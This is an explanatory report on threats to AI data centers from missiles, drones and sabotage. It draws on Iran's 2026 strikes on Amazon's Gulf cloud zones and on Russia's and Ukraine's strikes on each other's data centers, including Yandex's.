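# Protecting AI data centers against missiles, drones and sabotage

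## What is an AI data center, and what weapons can reach it?

An AI data center is a site of computer halls, power equipment and cooling plant where companies train AI models or run them for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, treats buildings as one data center when they share an owner or operator, hold chips made for AI and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart. Several such buildings on one site form a campus. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, counts more than 12,000 data centers of all kinds in 179 countries. It also cites a conservative tally of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026, with the trend clearest in the Middle East and in Russia's war against Ukraine.

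An AI data center differs from an ordinary one mostly in how much electricity it uses. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a traditional facility needs 20 megawatts or more, about what 15,000 to 20,000 American homes use. A rack (a cabinet of servers) with ordinary processors draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site needs heavy industrial equipment to supply the electricity and remove the heat.

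### The parts of a campus

The computer halls look like plain warehouses from outside. They hold rows of racks, the network equipment that connects thousands of chips into one machine, and batteries that supply power for the short time until backup generators start.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes much of the supporting equipment as being outdoors. Electricity arrives at a substation, where transformers lower the grid's voltage and switchgear (large circuit breakers and their controls) directs the current or cuts it off. Substations are usually outdoors in the United States but often inside buildings in China. Backup generators, mostly diesel, sit in rows beside the halls. Owners have often bought enough generators to power the whole site, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly cover only part of the load. Some campuses also run their own gas turbines.

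Cooling equipment usually sits around the halls or on their roofs, because its fans have to release heat into the open air. One exception is Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Optical fiber, most of it underground, connects the halls to each other, to other data centers and to users.

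Owners cannot keep a data center campus secret for long. Epoch AI finds and measures campuses using commercial satellite pictures and public permits. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers also cannot evade an attack. The United States moved B-1 bombers out of Britain in October 2026, but nobody can move a data center, and building a new one takes a great deal of money and labor.

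### Scale and cost

Data center size is usually measured by IT power, the electrical power that the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. The largest AI data center operating in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 was second at about 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. These capacity figures are estimates, and about one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than double New Carlisle's capacity.

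Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion, and buildings, land and electrical works for $12 billion. By this estimate, New Carlisle would cost roughly $39 billion. The first phase of Stargate UAE, the best-known project in a war zone, costs $30 billion according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt project. Its cost would fit Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt when the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads.

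So about two-thirds of the money is in the racks, inside the halls. Downtime is also expensive, even if every chip survives. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a typical American 1-gigawatt site costs $8.5 million per megawatt to own and run each year, or $8.5 billion in total. Each day the whole site is idle therefore wastes about $23 million, minus a small saving on electricity.

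### Why an attacker might choose one

Data centers are attractive targets for reasons beyond their price. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, written for the London defense institute RUSI after Iran struck Amazon's data centers in March 2026, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia argue that such a strike puts pressure on governments and companies at once. Gulf states had used cheap land and energy to attract American technology firms, hoping to depend less on oil. Drone attacks on those firms' buildings damage the region's reputation as a safe place to invest, and the firms also drive much of the growth in the American stock market. A strike can also disrupt daily life far from any front by stopping payments and banking apps. Vogt and Kollars note that one hit harms every organization that relies on the site, and that Iran later declared eighteen large technology companies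 legitimate military targets.

Military use of data centers gives attackers another motive to strike them. Armed forces use the same cloud providers (companies that rent out computing over the internet) as everyone else. Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud, and the US military uses Amazon's cloud for some of its work, including running Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence functions, as Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to determine how such centers support the enemy's military.

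Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings held any American or Israeli military work. Their doubt seems well founded, because cloud providers don't publish their client lists or where each client's work runs, and the work can move between regions. An attacker who targets a data center because of its military work is therefore mostly guessing. Jarnecki and Sylvia interpret the strikes as mainly a message to anyone who supports American forces.

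An attacker might also want to slow a rival's AI. In October 2026, Ukraine struck the data centers that housed all three supercomputers of Yandex, the Russian internet company. The supercomputers used American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, and Martin expects the loss to set Russian AI back further. It will barely affect the global AI race, since one estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university places Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Martin also describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's own data centers, so the damage to Russian AI may have been more a by-product than the purpose. The United States and China would have a much stronger motive to slow each other's AI.

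### The weapons

Iran's arsenal gives a usable yardstick, because analysts have described it in detail and because it reached the Gulf's data centers in 2026. A ballistic missile rises on a rocket and falls on a high arc at great speed. Ruhe and Cicurel (2026), in *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat*, a study for the Washington think tank JINSA, give Iran's ballistic missiles ranges of 300 to 3,000 kilometers and payloads of 350 to 1,500 kilograms. The shorter-range types are generally the more accurate. (Russia, China and the United States also have ballistic missiles that can cross oceans.)

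A cruise missile flies like an aircraft, usually low, and steers itself. Iran's land-attack versions have ranges of 700 to 2,000 kilometers. Precise guidance allows a smaller warhead; the Paveh, for example, carries 200 kilograms. Cruise missiles also have a longer record of use against data centers. Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022.

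Long-range drones are slower, weaker and much cheaper than missiles. The standard example is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia now also builds. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the missile-defense project at CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists a speed of about 180 kilometers per hour, a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometers and a payload of 20 to 50 kilograms. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) gives a payload of 40 to 90 kilograms. The payload figures probably differ because Russia has developed new warheads for the drone.

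Most writers price the drone at $20,000 to $50,000, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* calls a fraction of the cost of a cruise or ballistic missile. Phenomenal World (2026) traces this often-repeated figure to a handful of rough guesses, one of them close to $80,000. Even at the highest of these estimates, an attacker can afford to send many drones, and defending against them costs more. Reed puts the price of the interceptors fired at such drones at anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to several million each.

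Drones small enough for one person to carry have a short range, so someone has to launch them near the site. Distance from a war offers little protection against them, because a person can carry them to a site far from the fighting. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lists small drones among the threats that make bases harder to defend, both at home and abroad.

Saboteurs can also attack data centers from the ground. On October 18, 2026, somebody tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania. CEOBS reports claims that Russia commissioned the attempt, and thinks the more likely target was equipment for the satellite internet service Starlink. Arsonists had already attacked a Starlink ground station in Poland on September 23, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*.

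The table sets these threats side by side. The entries for nearby drones and for sabotage are orders of magnitude only.

| Threat | Typical range | Warhead | Price | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 300–3,000 km; intercontinental for the largest powers | 350–1,500 kg | Many times that of a long-range drone | Minutes |
| Cruise missile | 700–2,000 km | Around 200 kg and up | Many times that of a long-range drone | Up to two hours if tracked from launch; minutes if radar picks it up late |
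| Long-range drone | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–90 kg | $20,000–$50,000, perhaps up to $80,000 | Hours if tracked from launch; minutes if not |
| Short-range drone launched nearby | A few kilometers to a few tens of kilometers | Up to a few kilograms | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Seconds to minutes |
| Sabotage on the ground | At the site itself | Arson or small explosives | Low | Often none |

Sources seem to disagree about how much warning each weapon gives. *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel*, from the United States Institute of Peace, gives flight times from Iran to Israel of about 12 minutes for the newer ballistic missiles, two hours for cruise missiles and up to nine hours for drones, and concludes that the slower weapons leave more time to prepare. But Ruhe and Cicurel write that cruise missiles give less early warning than ballistic ones.

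A defender's warning time is limited by the weapon's flight time and depends on how early the weapon is detected. A ballistic missile's launch is conspicuous, and the missile climbs high enough for distant radars to track. A cruise missile or drone flying low can stay below a ground radar's horizon for most of its journey. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israelis usually receive an alert at least five minutes before the sirens sound for a missile from Iran. But Israel is far from Iran, and Ruhe and Cicurel warn that missiles fired across the Gulf can arrive within minutes and from several directions. That may be enough time for staff to reach a shelter, but not to move the server racks.

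### The vocabulary of defense

An interceptor is anything a defender launches to destroy an incoming weapon, from a missile costing millions to a cheap drone. Area defense protects a city or region. In the US military, the commander of a theater of war assigns large missile batteries such as Patriot according to a list of defended assets, so a data center that isn't on the list is covered only if it is close enough to something that is.

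Point defense protects one site with short-range weapons placed nearby. The US Air Force counts both missiles and electronic jammers as point defense. Saturation means sending more weapons at once than the defense can engage, and leakage is the share that gets through. According to *No Base Is Safe*, a US military essay from Air University, the point defenses now at US air bases may cope with isolated attacks but would probably not survive a saturation campaign.

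Other measures provide protection without shooting down weapons. Hardening means physical changes that let a site survive a hit, such as concrete, nets, wider spacing between pieces of equipment, or burial. Dispersal spreads the computing over many sites so that no single hit disables much of it.

Cloud providers already disperse their data centers to a mild degree, for reasons unrelated to war. They group them into availability zones of one or more data centers and design each zone to fail independently of the others nearby. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, explains in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) that Amazon has generally set up its services so that losing a single data center matters little, because others in the same zone take over its work. If several go down together, the remaining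 ones may not have the capacity to carry the load. A single salvo of drones can cause losses on that scale, which fires and power failures seldom do.

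## What did Iran's strikes do to Amazon's data centers in the Gulf?

The war began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran on February 28, 2026. In its first days, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had a region with three availability zones in the UAE and a separate region in Bahrain.

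The best record of what followed is the set of notices about both regions that AWS (2026) posted on its public status page from March 1 to September 15. AWS labels the UAE zones mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. This report uses those labels because press reports have been vague about which sites Amazon gave up on.

### The first two days

A strike hit mec1-az2, one of AWS's three UAE zones, at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1. AWS's first notices described only a local power problem, and AWS took about five hours to report that objects had struck the data center. The other two UAE zones kept working through the night. On the morning of March 2, about 17 hours after the first hit, mec1-az3 and a zone in Bahrain failed within minutes of each other. Jarnecki and Sylvia's analysis for RUSI dates both UAE strikes to before sunrise on March 1. They may have mistaken AWS's Pacific times for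 local ones, since the first hit came at 4:30 a.m. in Seattle.

During those 17 hours, AWS advised customers to start replacement servers in the other UAE zones or in another region, which is sound advice after an ordinary power failure. Customers who moved to mec1-az3 were cut off again the next morning.

The strike on mec1-az2 caused sparks and a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators, while it fought the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Backup generators can keep a data center running when the grid fails, but not when firefighters need all power to the building off. Across the struck sites, AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out the fires. Staff also had to repair cooling equipment and check that the buildings were safe to work in.

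A long-range drone carries too little explosive to level a large data center. Fire, water and the power cut probably caused much of the damage, though AWS has not published how much each contributed.

The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* put the number of disrupted AWS services at roughly 60.

### Why losing two zones was so much worse than losing one

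AWS built its main file storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone without losing files or going offline. S3 withstood such a loss on March 1. When mec1-az3 also failed, many attempts to save or fetch files were unsuccessful.

Databases had a related problem. A common design keeps one copy of a database in each of three zones and accepts a change only when a majority of the copies confirm it. This prevents copies that have lost contact from recording conflicting data, such as two different balances for the same bank account. The database can still accept changes if one zone fails, but if two fail, the remaining copy has no majority and cannot accept new data, even if its own building is undamaged. ClickHouse, a database company with customers in the UAE region, reported that its systems lost their quorum (the required majority) and could not take in data.

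The design assumes that zones fail independently, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of being down at a given moment, the chance that at least two are down together is 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03%. That assumption is reasonable when planning for broken transformers but not for a war, because whoever attacks one zone has the same reasons to attack the next.

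The remaining zone, mec1-az1, could not take over from the two damaged zones. Servers already running there mostly carried on, but customers could not start new ones, and some services had problems because they depended on the damaged zones. The outage also disrupted the web page and command-line tool that customers use to control their systems, at a time when they needed them to copy their data out. AWS had the web page working again by March 3, with some errors. By then customers could also save new files and read them back, but access to many older files still depended on repairing the buildings.

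### Iran's list and the April strikes

On March 31 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, named eighteen companies that it would treat as military targets. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) lists fourteen technology companies (Nvidia, Intel, Apple, Dell, HP, Cisco, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, IBM, Palantir, G42 and Spire Solution), along with Boeing, GE, Tesla and the bank JP Morgan. The IRGC accused American technology and AI firms of helping to design and track assassinations of Iranians. It said it would hit one company facility for each further assassination, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, and told people living within a kilometer of the companies' sites to leave.

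One of the eighteen, G42, is an AI company from Abu Dhabi, though Quartz described them all as American. Amazon is not on the list, but it was on an earlier one that the Iranian news agency Tasnim published after the March strikes.

Amazon was nevertheless among the next companies hit. On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry announced a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, without naming the company. The Financial Times then reported damage to Amazon's operations in Bahrain, citing a person familiar with the situation (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (Business Today, 2026) adds, from the same Financial Times report, that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecom company that manages Amazon's systems in Bahrain.

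Two other records support the Financial Times report. *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), from the software company Kong, shows that Kong's service in the Bahrain region went from reduced capacity in March to a major outage by April 2, after multiple zones were lost. AWS wrote in September that a second Bahrain zone had failed in April, making the whole region unavailable. The failure is therefore certain and its timing fits the strike, although AWS has not tied it to a particular attack. The ministry announced another fire on April 5, but it is unclear whether that was a separate attack or involved a technology company.

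The evidence for a strike on Oracle is much weaker. On April 2 the IRGC claimed to have hit data centers belonging to Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai's government media office called the Oracle claim false, The Star's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026) reported. A day later the office confirmed that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, injuring nobody. Its statement, quoted in w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), mentions no damage to a data center.

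Iran threatened the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the same w.media report. In a video released in early April, an Iranian military spokesman said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy energy and technology sites with American shareholders across the region. The video then showed satellite images of the campus. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) noted that this was the first time Iran had singled out the project by name.

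Iran threatened to strike an unfinished AI data center to deter attacks on its own power stations. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026), published on April 9 after a ceasefire, argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because Iran had already struck commercial data centers. The UAE has since revised its plans for the campus.

### What Amazon lost and what it is still recovering

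AWS's notices record how its expectations worsened.

| Date | UAE region | Bahrain region | AWS's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | mec1-az2 down | Working | Several hours, later no estimate |
| March 2 | mec1-az2 and mec1-az3 down | One zone down | At least a day |
| April 30 | Unreliable, with some work still running | Whole region down | Several months; billing suspended in both regions |
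| September 15 | Data held only in mec1-az2 lost; mec1-az1 and mec1-az3 still in recovery | All data held only in this region lost | Further news in the coming months for the UAE, and in early 2027 for Bahrain |

In its September notices, AWS said it could not restore access to "resources and data", meaning the servers, disks and databases that customers rented, where these existed only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2. It did not announce that it was abandoning any building, and it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE. Some accounts go further and describe the buildings themselves as lost, including Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) and the headline of Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

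In March AWS said mec1-az1 was operating normally, but in September it listed the zone as affected without explaining what had changed.

AWS customers in Bahrain had more warning than those in the UAE. Bahrain's second zone failed about a month after its first, and in that time AWS urged customers to copy their data elsewhere. AWS says most did. The database company MongoDB told users who still had systems in Bahrain that these could not be moved, backed up or restored. In September, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) was still urging users in the UAE to move their systems elsewhere.

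Customers resumed work in other regions, mainly by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach. AWS first recommended Europe, and later also the United States and Asia Pacific. ClickHouse moved its UAE customers to regions of their choice and then stopped offering the UAE region. The monitoring company Grafana suffered a complete outage there and advised customers to set up blank systems in another region, which would let them start monitoring again but without their old records (*Complete outage in prod-me-central-1*, 2026).

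How a customer fared therefore depended on whether it had a copy outside the region, and some governments make such copies difficult by requiring data to stay within their borders. Jarnecki and Sylvia argue that the strikes weaken the case for such rules, because a provider with data centers in many countries can move work out of a war zone. Their argument holds only for customers who are legally allowed to move and do so in time.

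### Intent, weapons, air defense and cost

Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE data centers on purpose. Iran was striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely at the time, and a data center is a large target. Haranas reported that the IRGC also claimed responsibility for the attacks, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

It is less clear whether Iran was targeting Amazon in Bahrain in March. The damage came from a near miss, so Iran may have aimed at Amazon and missed, or aimed at something nearby. Iranian media described the attack as deliberate, but the Oracle episode is a reason to be careful with such claims.

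*Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* takes the strikes as a sign that AI plays a critical role in the American war against Iran. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since Iran probably didn't know what was running in the buildings.

AWS has not disclosed how many drones Iran used. Two direct hits and a near miss in March imply at least three drones, but more may have missed or been shot down. Without the total, a rough price per drone isn't enough to calculate what the attack cost Iran.

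Air defenses were active in the UAE. Airwars (2026) records reports that debris from intercepted drones fell on the grounds of two houses in Dubai on the morning of March 1, hours before the first hit on Amazon. By March 13 the country had intercepted more than 1,500 drones and nearly 300 missiles, according to L'Orient Today's *Dubai building hit by debris from attack* (2026). But this doesn't show whether any battery covered Amazon's sites or whether anyone fired at the drones that hit them, so we can't judge from this case how well point defense would have worked.

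Amazon has not disclosed what the damage cost, but the company could absorb it. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest in nearly five years, and it had committed $220 billion to capital spending for the year. The worst losses probably fell on customers who had no copy of their data elsewhere, though AWS has not said how many there were.

### How far the case applies to AI training

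The strikes hit general-purpose cloud data centers. AWS's list of disrupted UAE services includes Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build them, so the strikes interrupted some AI work. Amazon has not disclosed how many AI chips the buildings held, and none of these accounts describes a large training run there.

Of the strikes' effects, the physical damage is the most likely to recur at an AI training campus, which also depends on exposed electrical and cooling equipment. Firefighters would have the same reasons to cut the power. Water would probably do more expensive damage there, since the racks account for most of the cost.

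Amazon's customers could restart elsewhere because their programs ran on ordinary servers, which AWS had in many other regions. A developer training a large AI model can't simply switch to another zone. The training run uses its linked chips as one machine, so losing part of a campus can halt all of it. Data is easier to protect, because developers regularly save the state of a model during training, and a recent copy at another site preserves almost all the work.

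A developer with good backups might lose only hours of training progress in a strike, but then wait months for another cluster of chips large enough to resume training. Justin Copie, who runs the Amazon partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas in September that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is.

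## What happened when Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers?

Russia and Ukraine each struck the other's data centers in 2026. Ukraine's targets included the buildings that housed Russia's most powerful publicly known AI computers, so its strikes came closer to an attack on AI training than Iran's strikes on Amazon did.

### The exchange of strikes

Russia damaged one of Kyiv's main data centers on July 2, during a missile attack that killed at least 13 people. According to Ukrainian News Agency's *One of the key Kyiv data centers damaged*, the local internet provider Undernet confirmed that the attack had destroyed equipment, but it could not say when service would return. Some subscribers lost service, and the company's website and support lines worked only intermittently. Russia may not have been aiming at the data center, since the attack also hit multi-story buildings and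 an ambulance station.

The strikes that began in late September were deliberate. By October 8, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies, including Cosmonova and Datagroup, according to *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* by Meduza, an independent Russian news site in exile. Russia's defense ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox".

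Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex with drones. The company runs a search engine and taxi, delivery, email and payment services, and it rents out computing through Yandex Cloud. The drones hit three of its six large data centers within four days.

| Date | Site | Condition on October 12 | Supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Shut down | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
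| October 9 | Kaluga | Several modules out of action | None |
| October 11 | Vladimir region | Shut down | Galushkin |

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reported the same sequence of events in *"Яндекс" заявил, что максимально ускорит восстановление дата-центров* (2026) and confirmed that the Vladimir center had stopped working entirely, so the basic facts don't depend on Ukrainian claims.

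Meduza (2026) reported that Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Andriy Kovalenko, a former head of the Ukrainian government's center against disinformation, wrote "Two can play that game" a few hours after the first strike.

The disruption mostly affected civilians. Russians could not call taxis, order deliveries, check their email or make payments. Some Yandex Pay users found their money frozen, and one complained of having none left for food. Yandex replied that the money was safe but could not say when everything would work again. There were also reports of problems at Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg and with services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar.

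Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed a benefit beyond retaliation, saying there was less hatred on social media because there were fewer Russian bots (automated accounts). Cybersecurity experts put Russian bot traffic at 49% of its usual level. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that Yandex was knowingly hosting propaganda, because an outage at a large cloud provider stops every customer's programs, whatever they do.

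### Why three strikes disrupted so much

Yandex had prepared to lose only one data center at a time. In regular drills, it shut down one of its six centers and shifted the work to the other five, according to BBC News Russian, cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. In October, it lost two centers completely and part of a third.

Such a reserve runs out quickly when several centers stop at once. Suppose the six centers are the same size and together carry as much work as any five could handle. Each normally runs at about 83% of its capacity. If two centers stop, the remaining four can do only 80% of the work, and if three stop, the others can do 60%. These figures are a rough guide, because Yandex's centers differ in size and Kaluga, the largest, was only partly out of action. To handle all the work after losing any three centers, the company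 would have had to run all six at half capacity or less, and so pay for about twice as much equipment as the work needs.

Losing a fifth of the computing capacity can also stop far more than a fifth of the services, because services depend on one another. A taxi app, for instance, needs maps, accounts and payments. Meduza suggests that attempts to move work away from Sasovo may have partly caused the failures that spread through the Russian internet on October 8.

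The strikes also came too close together for Yandex to rebuild its spare capacity. The second came a day after the first, and the third came two days after that. Sources in the Russian IT market told the business daily Kommersant that replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). After the third strike, Yandex Cloud switched to emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

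As in the UAE, an attacker had defeated a plan designed for accidents. On October 11, Yandex changed its user agreement to class drone and missile attacks as force majeure, which Meduza takes as another sign that the company had not planned for drones. The drills are better evidence, because Yandex's engineers could have planned for drones before its lawyers changed the agreement.

When Yandex's servers failed, many businesses that rented them had problems too, including banks, retailers, online marketplaces and news sites. Meduza says the crisis was so extensive partly because too much of Russia's data storage market depended on one company.

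How well a customer's data survived depended on what the customer had rented. Yandex said in 2019 that it kept copies of cloud storage files in several availability zones and updated every copy when a file changed. It did not automatically do the same for virtual machines, which are rented shares of a server that behave like separate computers. Customers had to back those up themselves, for example by paying for Yandex's backup service. A business without a backup could lose everything on its virtual machine, even if Yandex had spare capacity elsewhere.

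Yandex had set up servers in Kazakhstan in 2024, but people there still could not order taxis or food through its apps after the strikes. The apps probably still relied on systems in Russia.

The damage also stopped Yandex's support tools from working properly, so the company asked customers to write to its social media accounts instead. Amazon had a similar problem in the UAE, where customers lost the web page they needed to move their systems. Both cases are a reason to keep support and control systems at a different site from the services they manage.

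### Were the AI supercomputers damaged?

All three of Yandex's supercomputers were in the two data centers that shut down completely. Chervonenkis, the most powerful, ranked 19th in the world in 2021. Yandex used them to train its language models, among other things.

On October 15, Meduza (2026) republished an investigation by T-invariant, an independent science outlet, which had interviewed four computing specialists. The specialists were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They argued that smoke could have ruined machines that the flames never reached.

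Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, which fans draw through filters and past the racks. Air from a burning building carries soot, which conducts electricity. Soot that settles on a circuit board can bridge closely spaced contacts and cause short circuits. Combustion products can also corrode the metal connections over time. The investigation concluded that cleaning the equipment could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because Russia has trouble obtaining them.

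The specialists thought liquid-cooled parts would fare better in a fire. Yandex had begun adding liquid cooling in the summer of 2026, but the specialists doubted it had finished at every data center.

Yandex said nothing about the three supercomputers until October 26, when it announced that none had been damaged. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported that the company had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new ones. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported that they were not yet back online, but that Yandex planned to keep using them to train language models.

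Neither account is fully convincing. The specialists explained how smoke could have damaged the machines, but they inferred this from the cooling system's design, without an inspection. They also acknowledged that much would depend on the filters. The boards could have survived if the filters worked or if the fans stopped before much smoke got in.

Yandex's engineers could inspect the hardware, so the company was in a much better position to know. But it had good reasons to play down any damage. Its shares had fallen by more than 3% after the first strike, customers were deciding whether to stay, and admitting the loss of Russia's best AI computers would have given Ukraine a victory to advertise. Yandex took 18 days after the first strike to say that the machines were safe. The delay gives some reason to doubt the claim, though Yandex may simply have needed that long to inspect and move them.

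Most of the hardware probably survived, because Yandex would find it awkward to promise continued training on machines that no longer worked. It is less likely that three supercomputers in two disabled buildings suffered no damage. "Unharmed" could also describe racks that look intact but contain some failed boards.

A new benchmark result would be the best evidence of how much of Chervonenkis still works. The world ranking of supercomputers uses a standard calculation that keeps a whole machine busy, so a new score close to Chervonenkis's 2021 result, on the same chips, would show that nearly all of it still works. The old score staying on the list would not show this. An independent inspection would also be strong evidence, as would audited accounts that separated any write-off of AI chips from the loss of ordinary servers. A new Yandex language model would be weaker evidence, because the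 company could have trained it on other computers.

How far the strikes set back Russian AI depends partly on whether Yandex lost the chips. Connor Martin assumed it had when he forecast a further setback, and T-invariant assumed serious damage when it warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. If Yandex is right, the chips survived, but the strikes still delayed its work and forced a difficult move. Either way, Galushkin was out of use for at least 15 days and the other two for at least 18.

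Yandex's account also qualifies Martin's point that nobody can move a data center. The building has to stay, but between attacks an operator can move the racks, which hold about two-thirds of the value of a new AI data center. Yandex planned to spread its three clusters over different sites, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). It could separate them because they are independent of each other.

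A modern AI campus would be far harder to rescue in this way. Chervonenkis was a leading machine in 2021, but the largest campuses now draw around a gigawatt. Their owners would need another site with that much power and cooling, and a training run that needs all its chips linked together could not continue on racks scattered around a country.

### How Yandex recovered

Yandex restored its services mostly by moving to other sites. By October 14, Russia's digital ministry had helped it find reserve locations and the company had moved its key systems there, according to Chernikov's *Минцифры помогло Яндексу найти новые площадки после пожаров в ЦОД*. On October 29, 18 days after the last strike, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reported that the key functions of all its services were working again. Kommersant estimated that replacing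 the equipment could take up to six months, but a service can run on someone else's servers long before its own building is repaired.

Restoring access to people's files took longer. By October 28, Yandex had restored 96% of the data on Yandex Disk, its public file storage service. It was spreading the work across other companies' independent sites and bringing files back gradually to keep the service stable, according to the Moskva news agency's *Восстановлен доступ к 96% хранящихся на «Яндекс Диске» данных*. Some users had all their files by then, while others were still waiting. The share reached 99.55% by November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that it had risen to 99.99% by early December, when Yandex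 gave its own account of the repair.

Businesses that rented from Yandex Cloud did worse. On November 10, Yandex said that it had restored 97.16% of their data and could not recover the other 2.84%, citing critical damage to equipment and customers who had no backups on its platform. The loss could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), which based its estimate on Yandex Cloud's report for 2025. The 2.84% is a share of data, not of customers, so a small firm whose only machine was in a burned hall may have lost all its records.

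All these recovery figures come from Yandex. They are easier to trust than its statement about the supercomputers, because users can see whether their files open and would quickly complain if Yandex had exaggerated much.

Yandex said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Customers previously had to turn backups on themselves, but Yandex now turns them on for every new virtual machine unless the customer declines, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Automatic backups are cheap compared with concrete or air defense, and they would probably have prevented much of the permanent loss.

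Yandex also waived its cloud fees until the end of October and withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. It continued to spread Yandex Cloud across new independent locations in Russia's regions, without naming them. Meduza had suggested on the day of the first strike that Yandex might spread out its data centers, because the retailer Wildberries had moved its stock into smaller buildings after Ukraine struck its large warehouses.

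In Vesti.ru's *Эксперт рассказал, благодаря чему "Яндекс" смог оперативно восстановить данные*, Oraz Durdyev, who heads a Russian association of digital platforms, credited the recovery to companies keeping synchronized copies of data in several places. This is consistent with the difference between stored files and virtual machines. But his description of the recovery as quick was premature, because he spoke on October 18, when many users were still waiting for their files.

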